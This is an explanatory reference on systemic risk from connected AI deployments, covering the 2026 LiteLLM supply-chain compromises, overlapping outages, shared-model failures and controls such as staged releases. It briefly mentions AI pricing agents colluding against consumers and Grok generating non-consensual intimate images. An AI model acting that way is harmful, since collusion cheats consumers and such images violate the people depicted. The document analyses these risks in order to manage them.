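# Systemic risks from interconnected AI deployments: types, controls and limits

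## What makes a risk from connected AI systems systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole market, profession, public service or other system will break down, rather than just one part of it. Economists developed the concept to explain banking crises, and researchers and lawmakers have since extended it to artificial intelligence (AI) because of how organisations now use AI. Many buy the same models from the same few suppliers, their AI systems increasingly exchange messages with other AI systems, and some of those systems buy, sell or give advice in the same markets, so a fault in one place can do damage in many others.

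A case from March 2026 shows how far one fault can spread. LiteLLM is an open-source software package that lets a program send requests to more than 100 language models in a single format. The criminal group TeamPCP attacked it indirectly by tampering with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for weaknesses. LiteLLM's automated build process installed the tampered copy. Malicious code then entered two LiteLLM releases, which stayed online for 40 minutes, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The code collected access keys from the machines that installed it, including keys to cloud accounts and AI suppliers. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack exposed about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated software pipelines. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* names Cisco,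 Samsung, Deutsche Bahn, Munich Re and the London Stock Exchange Group among the exposed organisations.

CloudSEK describes its figures as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification, so 2,500 is an estimate of how many organisations the fault could reach, not a count of break-ins. The failure was in ordinary software that a great deal of AI use passed through, not in an AI model. Whether the case is systemic depends on how the term is defined.

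### The origin of the concept in finance

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the concept of systemic risk through the financial literature. In one of the most cited definitions, the economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott describe "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The standard example is the bank runs of the 1930s. A failing bank defaulted on its debts to other banks, and depositors elsewhere, unsure which bank would fail next, withdrew their money from sound ones, so each failure made another more likely. After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Schwarcz made this process central to the definition, in which an event sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets".

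Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk by its outcome, while Schwarcz defines it by the chain of events that leads there. In banking the outcome usually follows from such a chain, but in AI it can occur without one. Suppose 500 hospitals rely on one model and a faulty update disables it. All 500 lose the model at once, though no hospital has passed a failure to another. This is a common shock, a single event that hits many systems at the same time. Schwarcz's definition describes it poorly, but Kaufman and Scott's covers it whenever hospital care as a whole stops working, which makes theirs more useful for AI. In the LiteLLM case, a short chain from Trivy to LiteLLM led to a common shock for everyone who installed the two releases.

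### Four criteria

Hacker and colleagues draw four criteria from what definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems have in common. The first is scale and scope, meaning that the harm reaches a large portion of the system. The second is collective harm, which is damage that exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer. For example, if courts can no longer rely on documentary evidence, the loss is greater than the combined harm from the individual false documents. The third is that the harm may be irreversible. The fourth is complexity, meaning that the parts interact in ways that let a failure cascade along paths nobody can fully predict.

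These criteria are qualitative, and two are hedged, since harm is only "potentially" irreversible and exceeds the individual losses only "at times". They are better read as signs of systemic risk than as conditions that must all be met. Hacker and colleagues apply them broadly and conclude that large-scale discrimination, false statements by language models and the environmental effects of AI all qualify. The EU's AI Act has a narrower definition, tied to the most advanced general-purpose models. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, also take a broad view, counting both sudden collapse, such as a blackout after an error in an AI-run electricity grid, and slow erosion, such as political polarisation through social media.

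The list is so broad that it includes both carbon emissions and the collapse of a payment system, and it gives little help in telling them apart. Of the four criteria, collective harm best distinguishes a systemic event from one that is merely large. The LiteLLM case scores high on scale and complexity, and some of its harm has proved hard to undo, but no market closed and no public service stopped. The case is evidence that a route for systemic failure exists and that a fault can travel along it in under an hour.

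### Why a common harm need not be systemic

Language models sometimes produce false statements, called hallucinations. With enough users, such errors are common every day. Hacker and colleagues still regard a wrong birthday as a local problem. They say the same of a far more serious error, in which ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man with child murder, as long as such cases remain exceptional. They consider hallucinations systemic once the errors are widespread enough to erode trust in sources of information generally.

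A large number of mistakes creates a systemic risk only if something connects them. A million unrelated mistakes harm a million people, but each can in principle be corrected separately. Connected mistakes may all be the same mistake. If most law firms used one model and it misread a statute, the misreading could enter judgments, which later filings would cite as authority. People's responses can also connect mistakes, as when readers who have met too many falsehoods stop believing accurate reports too. Hacker and colleagues argue persuasively that this second process would be systemic. Measuring how far it has gone requires evidence beyond error rates.

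Failures that happen at about the same time do not necessarily share a cause. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all suffered outages within the same few hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, a failure at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic may be one of them, since *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it rents a data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. However, no public information confirms that the three outages had a common cause.

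The same uncertainty applied to a run of failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, JP Morgan Chase, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also judged the outages probably unconnected, but added that the vulnerabilities behind them might be connected. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, suggest one possible connection. AI tools are uncovering security flaws faster, companies hurry to patch them, and hurried patches can cause new glitches. Nobody has shown that this pressure contributed to the failures, but if it did, they would have separate immediate causes and a shared underlying cause.

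### How AI deployments affect one another

Much of the concern is about AI agents, which are systems that plan a step, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature, so a language model that answers one question and stops is not an agent. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. For example, an insurer may be the principal of an agent that processes claims, and a customer the principal of another agent that submits one. Most such agents run on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many products then build on. A tutoring service and a claims processor can run on the same foundation model without their users knowing.

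Deployments can affect one another through a shared component, through direct messages or through a shared environment.

A shared component may be a foundation model, a software package or a data centre. The organisations that depend on it may have no dealings with each other and may not know that they share anything. Many LiteLLM users would have had little reason to think about Trivy. Agents add another form of sharing, because an operator can run any number of copies from one specification. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw then appears identically in every copy, which does not happen in a workforce of people who think independently.

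Direct messages between agents include requests in ordinary language and structured calls from one program to another. One agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can pass between them. This is the closest parallel to how losses spread from bank to bank.

Agents in a shared environment influence each other without exchanging messages. For example, one trading agent sells, the price falls, and other agents respond to the lower price. Two AI office assistants that edit the same calendar or codebase are connected in the same way.

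Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely set out to make agents coordinate. Most used agents internally, where staff could check the output, or gave them narrow customer-facing jobs in which often only one agent was active at a time. The main exception was coding, where agents already start groups of worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Agents acting for different people or organisations met mostly by accident, in shared documents and calendars, although consumers' own agents were beginning to use company services. The consultations covered only a small selection of organisations, and practice is changing quickly.

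Shared components are already used at large scale. In October 2026 an attacker compromised LiteLLM for the second time. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious release, which was available for about two hours, and that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Even so, the figure suggests that a faulty release can reach many machines before anyone withdraws it.

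### Expected shortfall

Connections between deployments may leave the average loss unchanged while making the worst losses far larger. Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, shows this increase because it averages losses over only the worst cases, for example the worst 2.5%.

A hypothetical region has 1,000 clinics, each of which uses an AI system to handle its appointments and has to close when the system fails. Each system fails on one day in 100, so an average of ten clinics close per day. If the failures are independent, the daily number stays fairly near ten and averages about 18 over the worst 2.5% of days. Neighbouring clinics can probably take the patients from the closed ones.

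Now let all 1,000 clinics use the same system, which still fails on one day in 100. The average remains ten closures per day, but on most days there are none and on a few days there are 1,000. In a typical run of 1,000 days, the worst 2.5% amounts to 25 days. On ten of them every clinic closes, and on the other fifteen none does:

Expected shortfall = (10 × 1,000 + 15 × 0) / 25 = 400 closures per day.

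The average is the same, but the expected shortfall is more than twenty times higher. The harm may also be collective in Hacker and colleagues' sense, because when every clinic is shut on the same day, no neighbouring clinic can take the patients.

Observed losses are a poor basis for estimating this measure when common shocks are rare. In the example, an official who observed the shared system for 60 days would have a 55% chance of seeing no failure, and in that case would estimate the expected shortfall at zero. An estimate has to draw on knowledge of who depends on what, which organisations often lack.

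### Reversible and irreversible harm

Expected shortfall measures all losses in a single unit, so a clinic closure that ends the next morning counts the same whether or not a patient died for lack of treatment. Assessing a systemic risk therefore also requires asking whether anyone can repair the damage. A harm is irreversible if no later detection, correction or payment can undo it.

Outages tend to be relatively easy to reverse. The September failures ended within hours, and most users could resume their work. Credential theft is harder to undo. An organisation can make stolen keys worthless by replacing them, but it has to replace every one, and it cannot recall data that someone copied in the meantime. TechRadar reports that nearly five months after the March attack on LiteLLM, the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, although the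 organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

The October attack also began with a fault that had been removed without undoing its effects. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that LiteLLM's staff mistakenly published a file containing a master key in May. They quickly noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, and an attacker used it in October. The staff withdrew the malicious package from the main public registry within one hour and 43 minutes of its release, but within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was already trying stolen cloud logins.

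Hacker and colleagues argue that apologies and model updates cannot undo the effects on people whom a discriminatory system has systematically excluded. Compensation may cover their lost wages, but they cannot recover the years in which they would have built a career.

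## How the risks have been classified and how to test whether one is manageable

Researchers have sorted the risks from connected AI systems in at least five ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the agents' incentives, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by the type of harm. Hacker and colleagues sort by the level at which AI enters society, Darius and colleagues by the pattern of collective behaviour, and Reid and colleagues by who governs the agents. The choice matters in practice because an official working from a list of harms will look for victims first, while one working from a list of incentives will start with the agents' goals.

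| Classification | Sorts by | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Agents' incentives | Miscoordination, conflict and collusion, plus seven risk factors that can lead to them |
| Uuk and colleagues | Type of harm | Control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, warfare |
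| Hacker and colleagues | Level | Single model; several models; model and platform; model and institution |
| Darius and colleagues | Emergent pattern | 17 risks in seven groups: communication, effects of early events, long-run convergence, agents leaving, coalitions, shared resources, and combinations of simpler risks |
| Reid and colleagues | Who governs the agents | One organisation; several organisations under a shared framework; no central authority |

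### A faulty update at forty lenders

A hypothetical case shows how the five differ. Forty lenders screen loan applications with software built on the same foundation model. The developer releases an update that makes the model misread the bank statements of people with irregular pay, such as seasonal farm workers, and treat every month without wages as a sign of default. All forty lenders start refusing these applicants.

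Each lender normally refuses 30% of its applicants. Seasonal workers make up 5% of applicants, so once a lender refuses all of them, its overall refusal rate rises from 30% to 33.5%. A manager could easily attribute that to a weaker economy. The change is far larger for the workers. If the lenders used to decide independently, a worker who applied to five of them would have been refused by all five about once in 400 cases. After the update, this happens every time. Real lenders agree more often than they would by chance, so the 1-in-400 figure is too low. Even so, the update has removed the usual remedy for one lender's mistake, which is to apply to another.

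### Why the lenders failed together

Hammond and colleagues define their three failure modes by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, while conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. In collusion, agents cooperate where society wants them to compete, as in a market.

The lender case fits none of these. The lenders' systems have no common goal, are not in conflict over the applicants, and have not coordinated with each other, although forty simultaneous refusals may look like collusion from outside. This distinction would be useful to a competition authority, which might otherwise search for an agreement that does not exist.

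The seven risk factors cover the case better. They are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (new goals or abilities that arise only in a group) and multi-agent security. Correlated failure among similar systems falls under network effects. Hammond and colleagues say the factors may overlap and may be incomplete. They also concede in a footnote that some risks depend on agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives, which is true of the faulty update. Their scheme is strongest where agents' goals cause the trouble. For example, a lender's agent and a borrower's agent may each serve their principal faithfully and still come into conflict, because the principals want different things.

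The lender case clearly fits the single-model level of Hacker and colleagues' classification, which covers failures that follow from the widespread adoption of one model. Their example is a language model whose biased outputs spread into hiring, lending and content moderation. The multi-model level covers models trained on similar data that fail together. The model-platform level covers AI built into large online services, as when Grok produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on X. The model-institution level covers AI inside bodies such as police forces, whose predictive systems can carry old biases into decisions about where to send officers.

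Sorting by level directs attention to the developer, who can correct the fault for all forty lenders at once. It helps less as the event develops. If loan officers come to rely on the model and stop reviewing its refusals, the problem also belongs at the model-institution level. If a rival developer has trained a model on the faulty model's outputs, the problem involves several models. The level also does not indicate how fast the harm grows or whether anyone can reverse it.

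### Who suffers and what happens afterwards

Uuk and colleagues selected 86 documents from an initial 1,781 and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk in them. They used the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk instead of the financial one. They deliberately did not assess whether the risks were plausible, so the list shows which categories of risk scholars have written about, not which are likely.

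The lender case would fall under economy and fundamental rights, and also under discrimination if, for instance, most of the seasonal workers belonged to one ethnic group. These labels describe the harm to people, which a technical account could miss. The developer's incident log might record only an error in reading bank statements, not who lost access to credit.

The same labels give little information about the cause. "Discrimination" would also apply if a lender had trained its own model on biased records, which would need a different fix. The categories also differ in kind. Governance is a failure of oversight, which can allow many harms, while irreversibility is a property that several of the other harms may have.

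Darius and colleagues cover only risks that arise when agents interact. Their scheme therefore excludes the update itself, because forty systems that make the same mistake separately have not interacted. It is more useful for classifying what happens afterwards. One of their 17 risks, initial signal propagation, occurs when connected systems reinforce an early decision that may have been wrong. Their example is a welfare administration scenario extrapolated from real cases such as SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. One agent labels a citizen high-risk, other departments' agents adopt the label, and later decisions rely on it. Citizens who expect trouble then claim fewer benefits, which the system treats as a fall in need.

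Something similar could happen to borrowers. The refusals might enter credit files, which other lenders' systems might then treat as evidence of bad risk. Refusals would continue after the developer had corrected the model, and workers who gave up applying would disappear from the data. This scenario is hypothetical, and Darius and colleagues leave prevention to future work.

### Who could intervene

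Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. An insurer's internal claims system is an example.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, which they either agree among themselves or take from a platform. Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace work this way.
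- In open environments, agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure and no central authority exists. Any common rules depend on voluntary adoption.

An organisation can correct its own agents in all three tiers. It needs a shared framework to influence other organisations' agents, or collective action where no such framework exists.

The tiers make the lenders' risk look more manageable than it is. Reid and colleagues study only failures between agents, and they treat an organisation and its model's supplier as joint deployers of one agent. The tiers therefore classify the case as forty separate examples of singular governance, each apparently within one lender's control, and leave out the lenders' common dependence on the developer.

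They do discuss monoculture, the reliance of many deployments on the same model, and show that it is harder to detect at each successive tier. An organisation knows which models its own agents use. It can learn which models its partners use only if their shared agreement requires disclosure, and in an open environment it cannot verify which models others use. If the forty lenders belonged to a common scheme for exchanging credit data, it could require them to name their models, and someone could then count how many relied on the same one.

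An organisation can also misjudge its tier. A lender may design its application website for people, but once applicants send their own AI agents to fill in the forms, the system includes agents that the lender does not govern.

### Six mechanisms

A control works by interrupting the process that causes a harm, so choosing one requires knowing how the harm arises. At least six mechanisms could produce the same refusals, and a control that stops one mechanism may have no effect on another.

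| Mechanism | How it could produce the same refusals | A control that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failure | An update introduces a fault into the model that all the lenders use | Release updates to a few lenders first, and keep the older version available |
| Spread between agents | One lender's agent wrongly marks seasonal workers as fraud risks and passes the mark to other lenders' agents | Verify marks before acting on them, then trace and delete the false ones |
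| Simultaneous reaction | Different models all respond to the same poor employment figures | Limit how fast a lender can tighten its criteria |
| Strategic behaviour between agents with different owners | Lenders' agents learn that it pays not to compete for these customers | Monitor the market for parallel conduct |
| Mass reliance by users | Most applicants use one AI assistant, which advises them to leave out seasonal income | Correct the assistant, and offer advice from an independent source |
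| Overload or displacement of institutions | AI-written applications swamp the staff who assess unusual cases, or the lenders have dismissed those staff | Limit the volume of applications, and retain trained assessors |

Withdrawing the update would fix the shared failure but would not remove a false fraud mark. A second model would protect a lender against the faulty update, but it might respond to poor employment figures in the same way as the first. The rest of this reference is organised by mechanism rather than by harm mainly because a control that works against one mechanism may not work against another.

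One way to tell shared failure from spread is to ask what would have happened if the first lender to go wrong had worked correctly. The other 39 would still have refused the seasonal workers if the failure was shared, but not if the mistake had spread from the first lender. Simultaneous reaction differs from both because it needs no faulty component. Each system may respond sensibly to the news, and the damage comes from the number that respond at once.

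Real events often mix mechanisms. The March attack on LiteLLM, for example, combined spread with shared failure. The lender case could begin with an update, continue through credit files and end with a complaints service that cannot handle the volume. One mechanism can also produce the effects of another. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that agents that defer to one another more under stress can fail together even if they don't share a model. It is therefore better to assign a mechanism to each stage of an event than to the event as a whole.

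One drawback of sorting risks by mechanism is that investigators may not know the mechanism when they need it. In the September outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, for example, the disruption was obvious, but it was unclear whether the causes were linked. In the first hours of an incident, a list of harms may be more useful because it helps identify who needs assistance.

### Five tests of manageability

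Knowing the mechanism does not guarantee that anyone can control it. The following five questions are this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard:

1. Can anyone see the failure as it develops?
2. Can someone act on it?
3. Does the control take effect in time?
4. Can the damage be undone?
5. Has anyone shown that the control works?

The second question comes from Reid and colleagues, who identify for each failure which party is in a position to act. The weight on detection and reversal comes from Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They adapt the formula that banks use for expected credit losses, which multiplies the probability of default, the exposure and the share of the exposure that the bank will not recover. For harm by AI agents, they replace the bank's recovery rate with recoverability:

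Recoverability = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of repairing it once detected

Severity = size of the harm × (1 − recoverability)

Suppose lenders have a 90% chance of detecting a wrongful refusal in time and a 50% chance of repairing it once they detect it. Recoverability is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 50%, and if repair were impossible, recoverability would be zero no matter how good detection was.

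These chances may also worsen together. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker can, at the same time, induce harmful actions, suppress the logs that would reveal them and gain wider access. In their simulation, the expected loss was 2.1 times the figure obtained by multiplying the separate averages. The inputs are illustrative, so the multiple is not an estimate for any real deployment, but multiplying the averages understated the loss, which is a good reason to distrust separate estimates.

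Averaging the five answers into a score would be a mistake because controls do different jobs. As Nagaraj and Lee note, spare capacity for human review cannot substitute for an ability to reverse damage. But prevention can make a weak answer matter less. If the developer is allowed to send an update to only four of the forty lenders in the first month, refused workers can still go to the other 36, and slow detection does less harm. The tests also leave out the likelihood and size of a failure. A rare failure that nobody can reverse may deserve more attention than a frequent one that passes every test.

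The lender case shows why anyone asking whether a risk is visible must specify to whom. Each lender sees a rise of 3.5 percentage points, which is easy to miss or misread. A regulator or credit bureau that compared lenders could notice that all of them were refusing the same people. Such comparisons have to be arranged deliberately because, as Reid and colleagues explain, each organisation's logs and monitoring normally stop at its own boundary.

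Someone must have both the power and a motive to act. The developer can withdraw the update for everyone, and a lender can return to the older version if its contract allows. But Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a cascade that travels through shared infrastructure such as model registries and identity providers. In other cases, those who could act have little reason to. When pricing agents collude, for instance, the organisations that run them usually profit, and consumers bear the cost.

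Whether a control acts in time depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how long it takes to detect the problem, decide on a response and carry it out. If each of the forty lenders handles 500 applications a day, seasonal workers submit 1,000 of the 20,000 total, of which the lenders would normally approve 700. After three weeks, the update would have caused about 14,700 wrongful refusals, even if the developer could then withdraw it in minutes. Some harms leave far less time to respond, as the thefts of access keys through LiteLLM showed.

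A single event can cause both reversible and irreversible damage, so the question about repair must be answered separately for each. The lenders could reopen the refused applications and offer the loans, which would largely compensate a worker who could wait. A worker who had lost a house to another buyer could not get it back this way. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, because detection and repair come too late.

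The question about evidence is often the hardest to answer. Reid and colleagues offer their controls as a selection that "could in principle" address each failure, and Nagaraj and Lee have not calibrated their model to any real deployment or market. The strongest evidence is a record of stopping real failures, followed by experiments with working AI systems, then simulations, and finally arguments that a control should work. Reid and colleagues warn that tests before deployment usually simplify the setting, and that the results become outdated as the surrounding agents change. Their example is a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents and, six months later, has to compete with dozens.

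## Many services failing together because they share a model or supplier

Forty lenders that use the same foundation model can fail together in two ways. The supplier's service may stop, leaving them all without answers, or the model may keep running but give wrong answers because of a faulty update or tampering by an attacker. Lenders that use models from different developers can also fail together. Their models may all misread applicants' irregular pay in the same way, perhaps because the developers trained them on similar data.

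An outage is obvious within minutes, and a lender with a second supplier can switch. A faulty model is harder to notice because its answers look normal, but switching still works once someone finds the fault. When separate models make the same mistake, switching doesn't help, and a lender that compares their answers won't detect the mistake.

### Outages at a shared supplier

A power failure at a London data centre on 20 October 2026 disrupted 38 Google Cloud products. EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026) reports that the incident lasted seven hours and 52 minutes. Google had restored service for most customers by the afternoon, according to Euronews' *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks* (2026). Most of the digital bank Revolut's services, including card payments and cash withdrawals, were wholly or partly unavailable.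 A person familiar with the matter linked Revolut's problems to Google's, according to The Straits Times' *Google Cloud services face outage in London* (2026). The effects reached Singapore, where Revolut listed 27 services as partly unavailable. Customers of Lloyds and HSBC also had trouble reaching their accounts that day, but it is unclear whether the cause was the same.

The London case is relevant because AI services run in the same kind of data centre, although no AI model failed there. A bank's AI supplier and its payment system may both depend on one data centre, so both could fail if it loses power.

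ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India, but these figures give only a rough idea of the scale because most users never file a complaint. Single outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three services to go down at once. Microsoft's, Amazon's and Cloudflare's cloud services had reported no major incident at the time, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Even separate failures within a few hours of each other can cause customers much the same trouble as a shared one.

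Financial regulators had warned of such events a few days earlier. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, he described frontier AI as a risk to the financial system. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) dates the letter to 28 August. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* quotes his call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey also warned that finance relies on "highly concentrated third-party service providers".

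The letter is a regulator's judgement about what could happen, not a measurement, and it is mainly about cyberattacks. Its summary emphasises recovery after an incident and the resilience of critical suppliers (FSB, 2026). Those measures address outages and attacks, but they would not help if separate models made the same mistakes. The October failure in London fitted the warning about shared dependencies, although a loss of power caused it. The failure disrupted services at several financial institutions besides Revolut, according to *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, an FSB speech from the following week.

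### A faulty or compromised model

The closest large example of a faulty update comes from ordinary software. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a global IT outage. Randall reports a loss of about $5.4 billion, a figure Canadian regulators used in a case study of dependence on outside suppliers. Affected computers stopped working, so the fault was at least easy to notice.

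An update that worsens a model's judgement might not stop any service from running. Nagaraj and Lee describe a hypothetical group of hospital triage assistants that all run on one clinical model. An update makes the model worse at judging how urgent cases are, and the patients of every assistant suffer at once. Adding more assistants gives no protection, because the new ones receive the same update.

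A popular model is a more attractive target for deliberate attacks if compromising it takes the same resources however many organisations use it, while the attacker's gain grows with the number of users. Nagaraj and Lee show that under these conditions the risk rises as more agents depend on the model. However, the first condition may not hold, because a large developer can afford better security than a small one, which may make its model harder to compromise.

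### Why adding agents does not dilute a common shock

An insurer with many independent policies can predict its average claim quite accurately. Nagaraj and Lee prove that operators of many AI agents cannot rely on the same effect if the agents share a model. In their theorem, each agent's loss has two parts. The first comes from a common shock, which occurs with probability p and costs M. The second is the agent's own losses, which average μ and are independent of the shock and of other agents' losses. Some agents may be more exposed to the shock than others, as long as the average exposure is 1.

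The result follows in three steps:

1. The average loss across all agents equals the shock, if it occurs, plus the average of the agents' own losses.
2. As the number of agents grows, their own losses average out to μ. The shock does not average out, because it hits all of them together. The average loss therefore approaches M + μ with probability p, and μ otherwise.
3. Expected shortfall at level τ is the average over the worst 1 − τ of cases. If p is no larger than 1 − τ, every case with a shock falls within that worst share and makes up p/(1 − τ) of it.

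Expected shortfall therefore tends to

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

Suppose a shock costs 100 per agent and has a 1% probability, each agent's own losses average 1, and τ is 97.5%:

Expected loss = 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2

Expected shortfall = 100 × 0.01 / 0.025 + 1 = 41

The operator cannot get below the second figure by adding agents. If the same expected loss of 2 came entirely from independent failures, the expected shortfall would fall towards 2 as the number of agents grew. The 1,000 clinics with one appointment system are a special case of the formula where μ is zero.

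Nagaraj and Lee also checked the algebra by simulating up to 2,048 agents with different illustrative numbers. They obtained an expected shortfall of 0.752, compared with 0.750 from the formula.

The floor depends heavily on p, which, as with the clinics, is hard to estimate from past failures. In the example, the expected shortfall is 5 when p is 0.1% and 101 when p is 2.5%. The theorem is therefore a good argument against treating a large number of agents as a safety margin, but it is of little use for deciding how much money or spare capacity to hold in reserve.

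### Separately built models that make the same mistakes

Using different models across services helps only if the models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question with three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that both err would agree by chance only a third of the time.

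The 60% figure leaves out every question that the second model answered correctly, so it does not mean that a second model repeats 60% of the first model's mistakes. Some of the agreement may come from the questions themselves. A badly worded question can lead any reader to the same wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will both be marked wrong.

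Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. One possible reason is that better models no longer make scattered mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining errors are on hard or ambiguous questions that all of them get wrong. Newer models might therefore be no more diverse than older ones. The 60% figure describes models from 2025 or earlier, so applying it to models from late 2026 would be a guess.

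*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. Systems that shared training data failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on a shared foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task. Counting how many organisations use each model is therefore a useful but imperfect first measure of monoculture. It can overstate the risk if lenders using the same foundation model refuse different people, and understate it if lenders using different models trained on the same loan records refuse the same people.

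### Second suppliers and fallbacks

The September outages are a rough test of how much a second supplier helps. CircleID reports that Claude's problems began at about 13:23 GMT, and Xinhua reports that they had ended by 16:16, nearly three hours later. OpenAI's main fault lasted from about 14:43 to 15:17. A company that normally used Claude and could switch at once to ChatGPT would have been without both for about 34 minutes, although OpenAI recorded a further period of errors later.

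A company with Grok as its back-up would have fared much worse. Grok's problems began at about 13:30, and some of its services were down for around three and a half hours, so both Grok and Claude could have been unavailable until Claude recovered. Because of Anthropic's reported data-centre lease, a customer who pairs Claude with Grok may depend on SpaceX for both. An organisation therefore has to ask where each model runs as well as who developed it.

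Even an independent second supplier may lack the capacity to take on all of a failed supplier's customers at once. Suppose one supplier handles 50% of all requests, a second handles 30%, and the second can increase its output by a fifth. If the first fails and all its customers turn to the second, the second can absorb only 6 of those 50 percentage points. This can happen even if each customer has successfully tested the switch on an ordinary day. *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab*, guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, therefore asks firms whether they have tested their back-ups for a disruption that also hits other firms relying on the same back-up provider. The guidance does not require such a test.

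A fallback that needs no AI supplier avoids the problem. A lender could keep enough trained staff to handle its most urgent applications, or use a simple scoring rule that runs on its own computers. After a cyberattack even those computers may be unusable, which is why Bailey's letter calls for the ability to restore systems from "bare metal", by rebuilding them on empty machines. These fallbacks cost money every year and are slower than the service they replace. Staff also need regular practice, because those who have not assessed an application for two years will probably do it badly.

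### Different models for checking

A second model can also check the first model's work while both are running. Suppose a model reads 1,000 loan files and misreads 100 of them. An independent checker that errs on 10% of files would misread about ten of those 100. If each file had three equally likely wrong readings, the checker would repeat the first model's mistake in about three.

Now suppose the same files are difficult for the checker, which misreads 30 of the 100 and gives the same wrong reading in 60% of those cases. Eighteen mistakes would then go unnoticed, about six times as many as if the models' errors were uncorrelated. The two models would still disagree on the other 82 misread files, which a person could then examine. Checking with a different model is therefore worth doing, as long as nobody treats agreement between the models as proof that they are right. Similarly, Kim and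 colleagues found that a model grading other models tends to overrate those that share its errors.

### Limits on shared exposure

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that lowering the floor requires limiting dependence on any single foundation model before a failure occurs. How far the floor drops depends on what the services use instead.

Suppose the agents in the worked example divide equally between two models, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault. A fault in one model now causes an average loss of 50 per agent instead of 100, but the chance of at least one fault almost doubles. The expected shortfall over the worst 0.5% of cases falls from 101 to 52, but over the worst 2.5% it is still 41. More models would be needed to lower that figure much, and ten independent ones would bring it down to about 13.

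The split is useful even though the figure of 41 does not change. If hospitals can cope when half their systems fail but not when all of them do, dividing the systems between two models with independent faults cuts the probability of a breakdown from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Even a weak correlation between faults can greatly reduce this benefit. If a fault in one model brings a 10% chance of a fault in the other, the probability is 1 in 1,000.

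Moving work off shared models altogether has a more direct effect. If people handled half of the work, with the same ordinary losses and no exposure to the shock, the floor would fall from 41 to 21. A staged release lowers exposure temporarily. When only a tenth of the agents receive an update at first, the floor is 5, provided someone detects the fault before the rest receive it. Staged release does not protect against outages or weaknesses that were in the model from the start.

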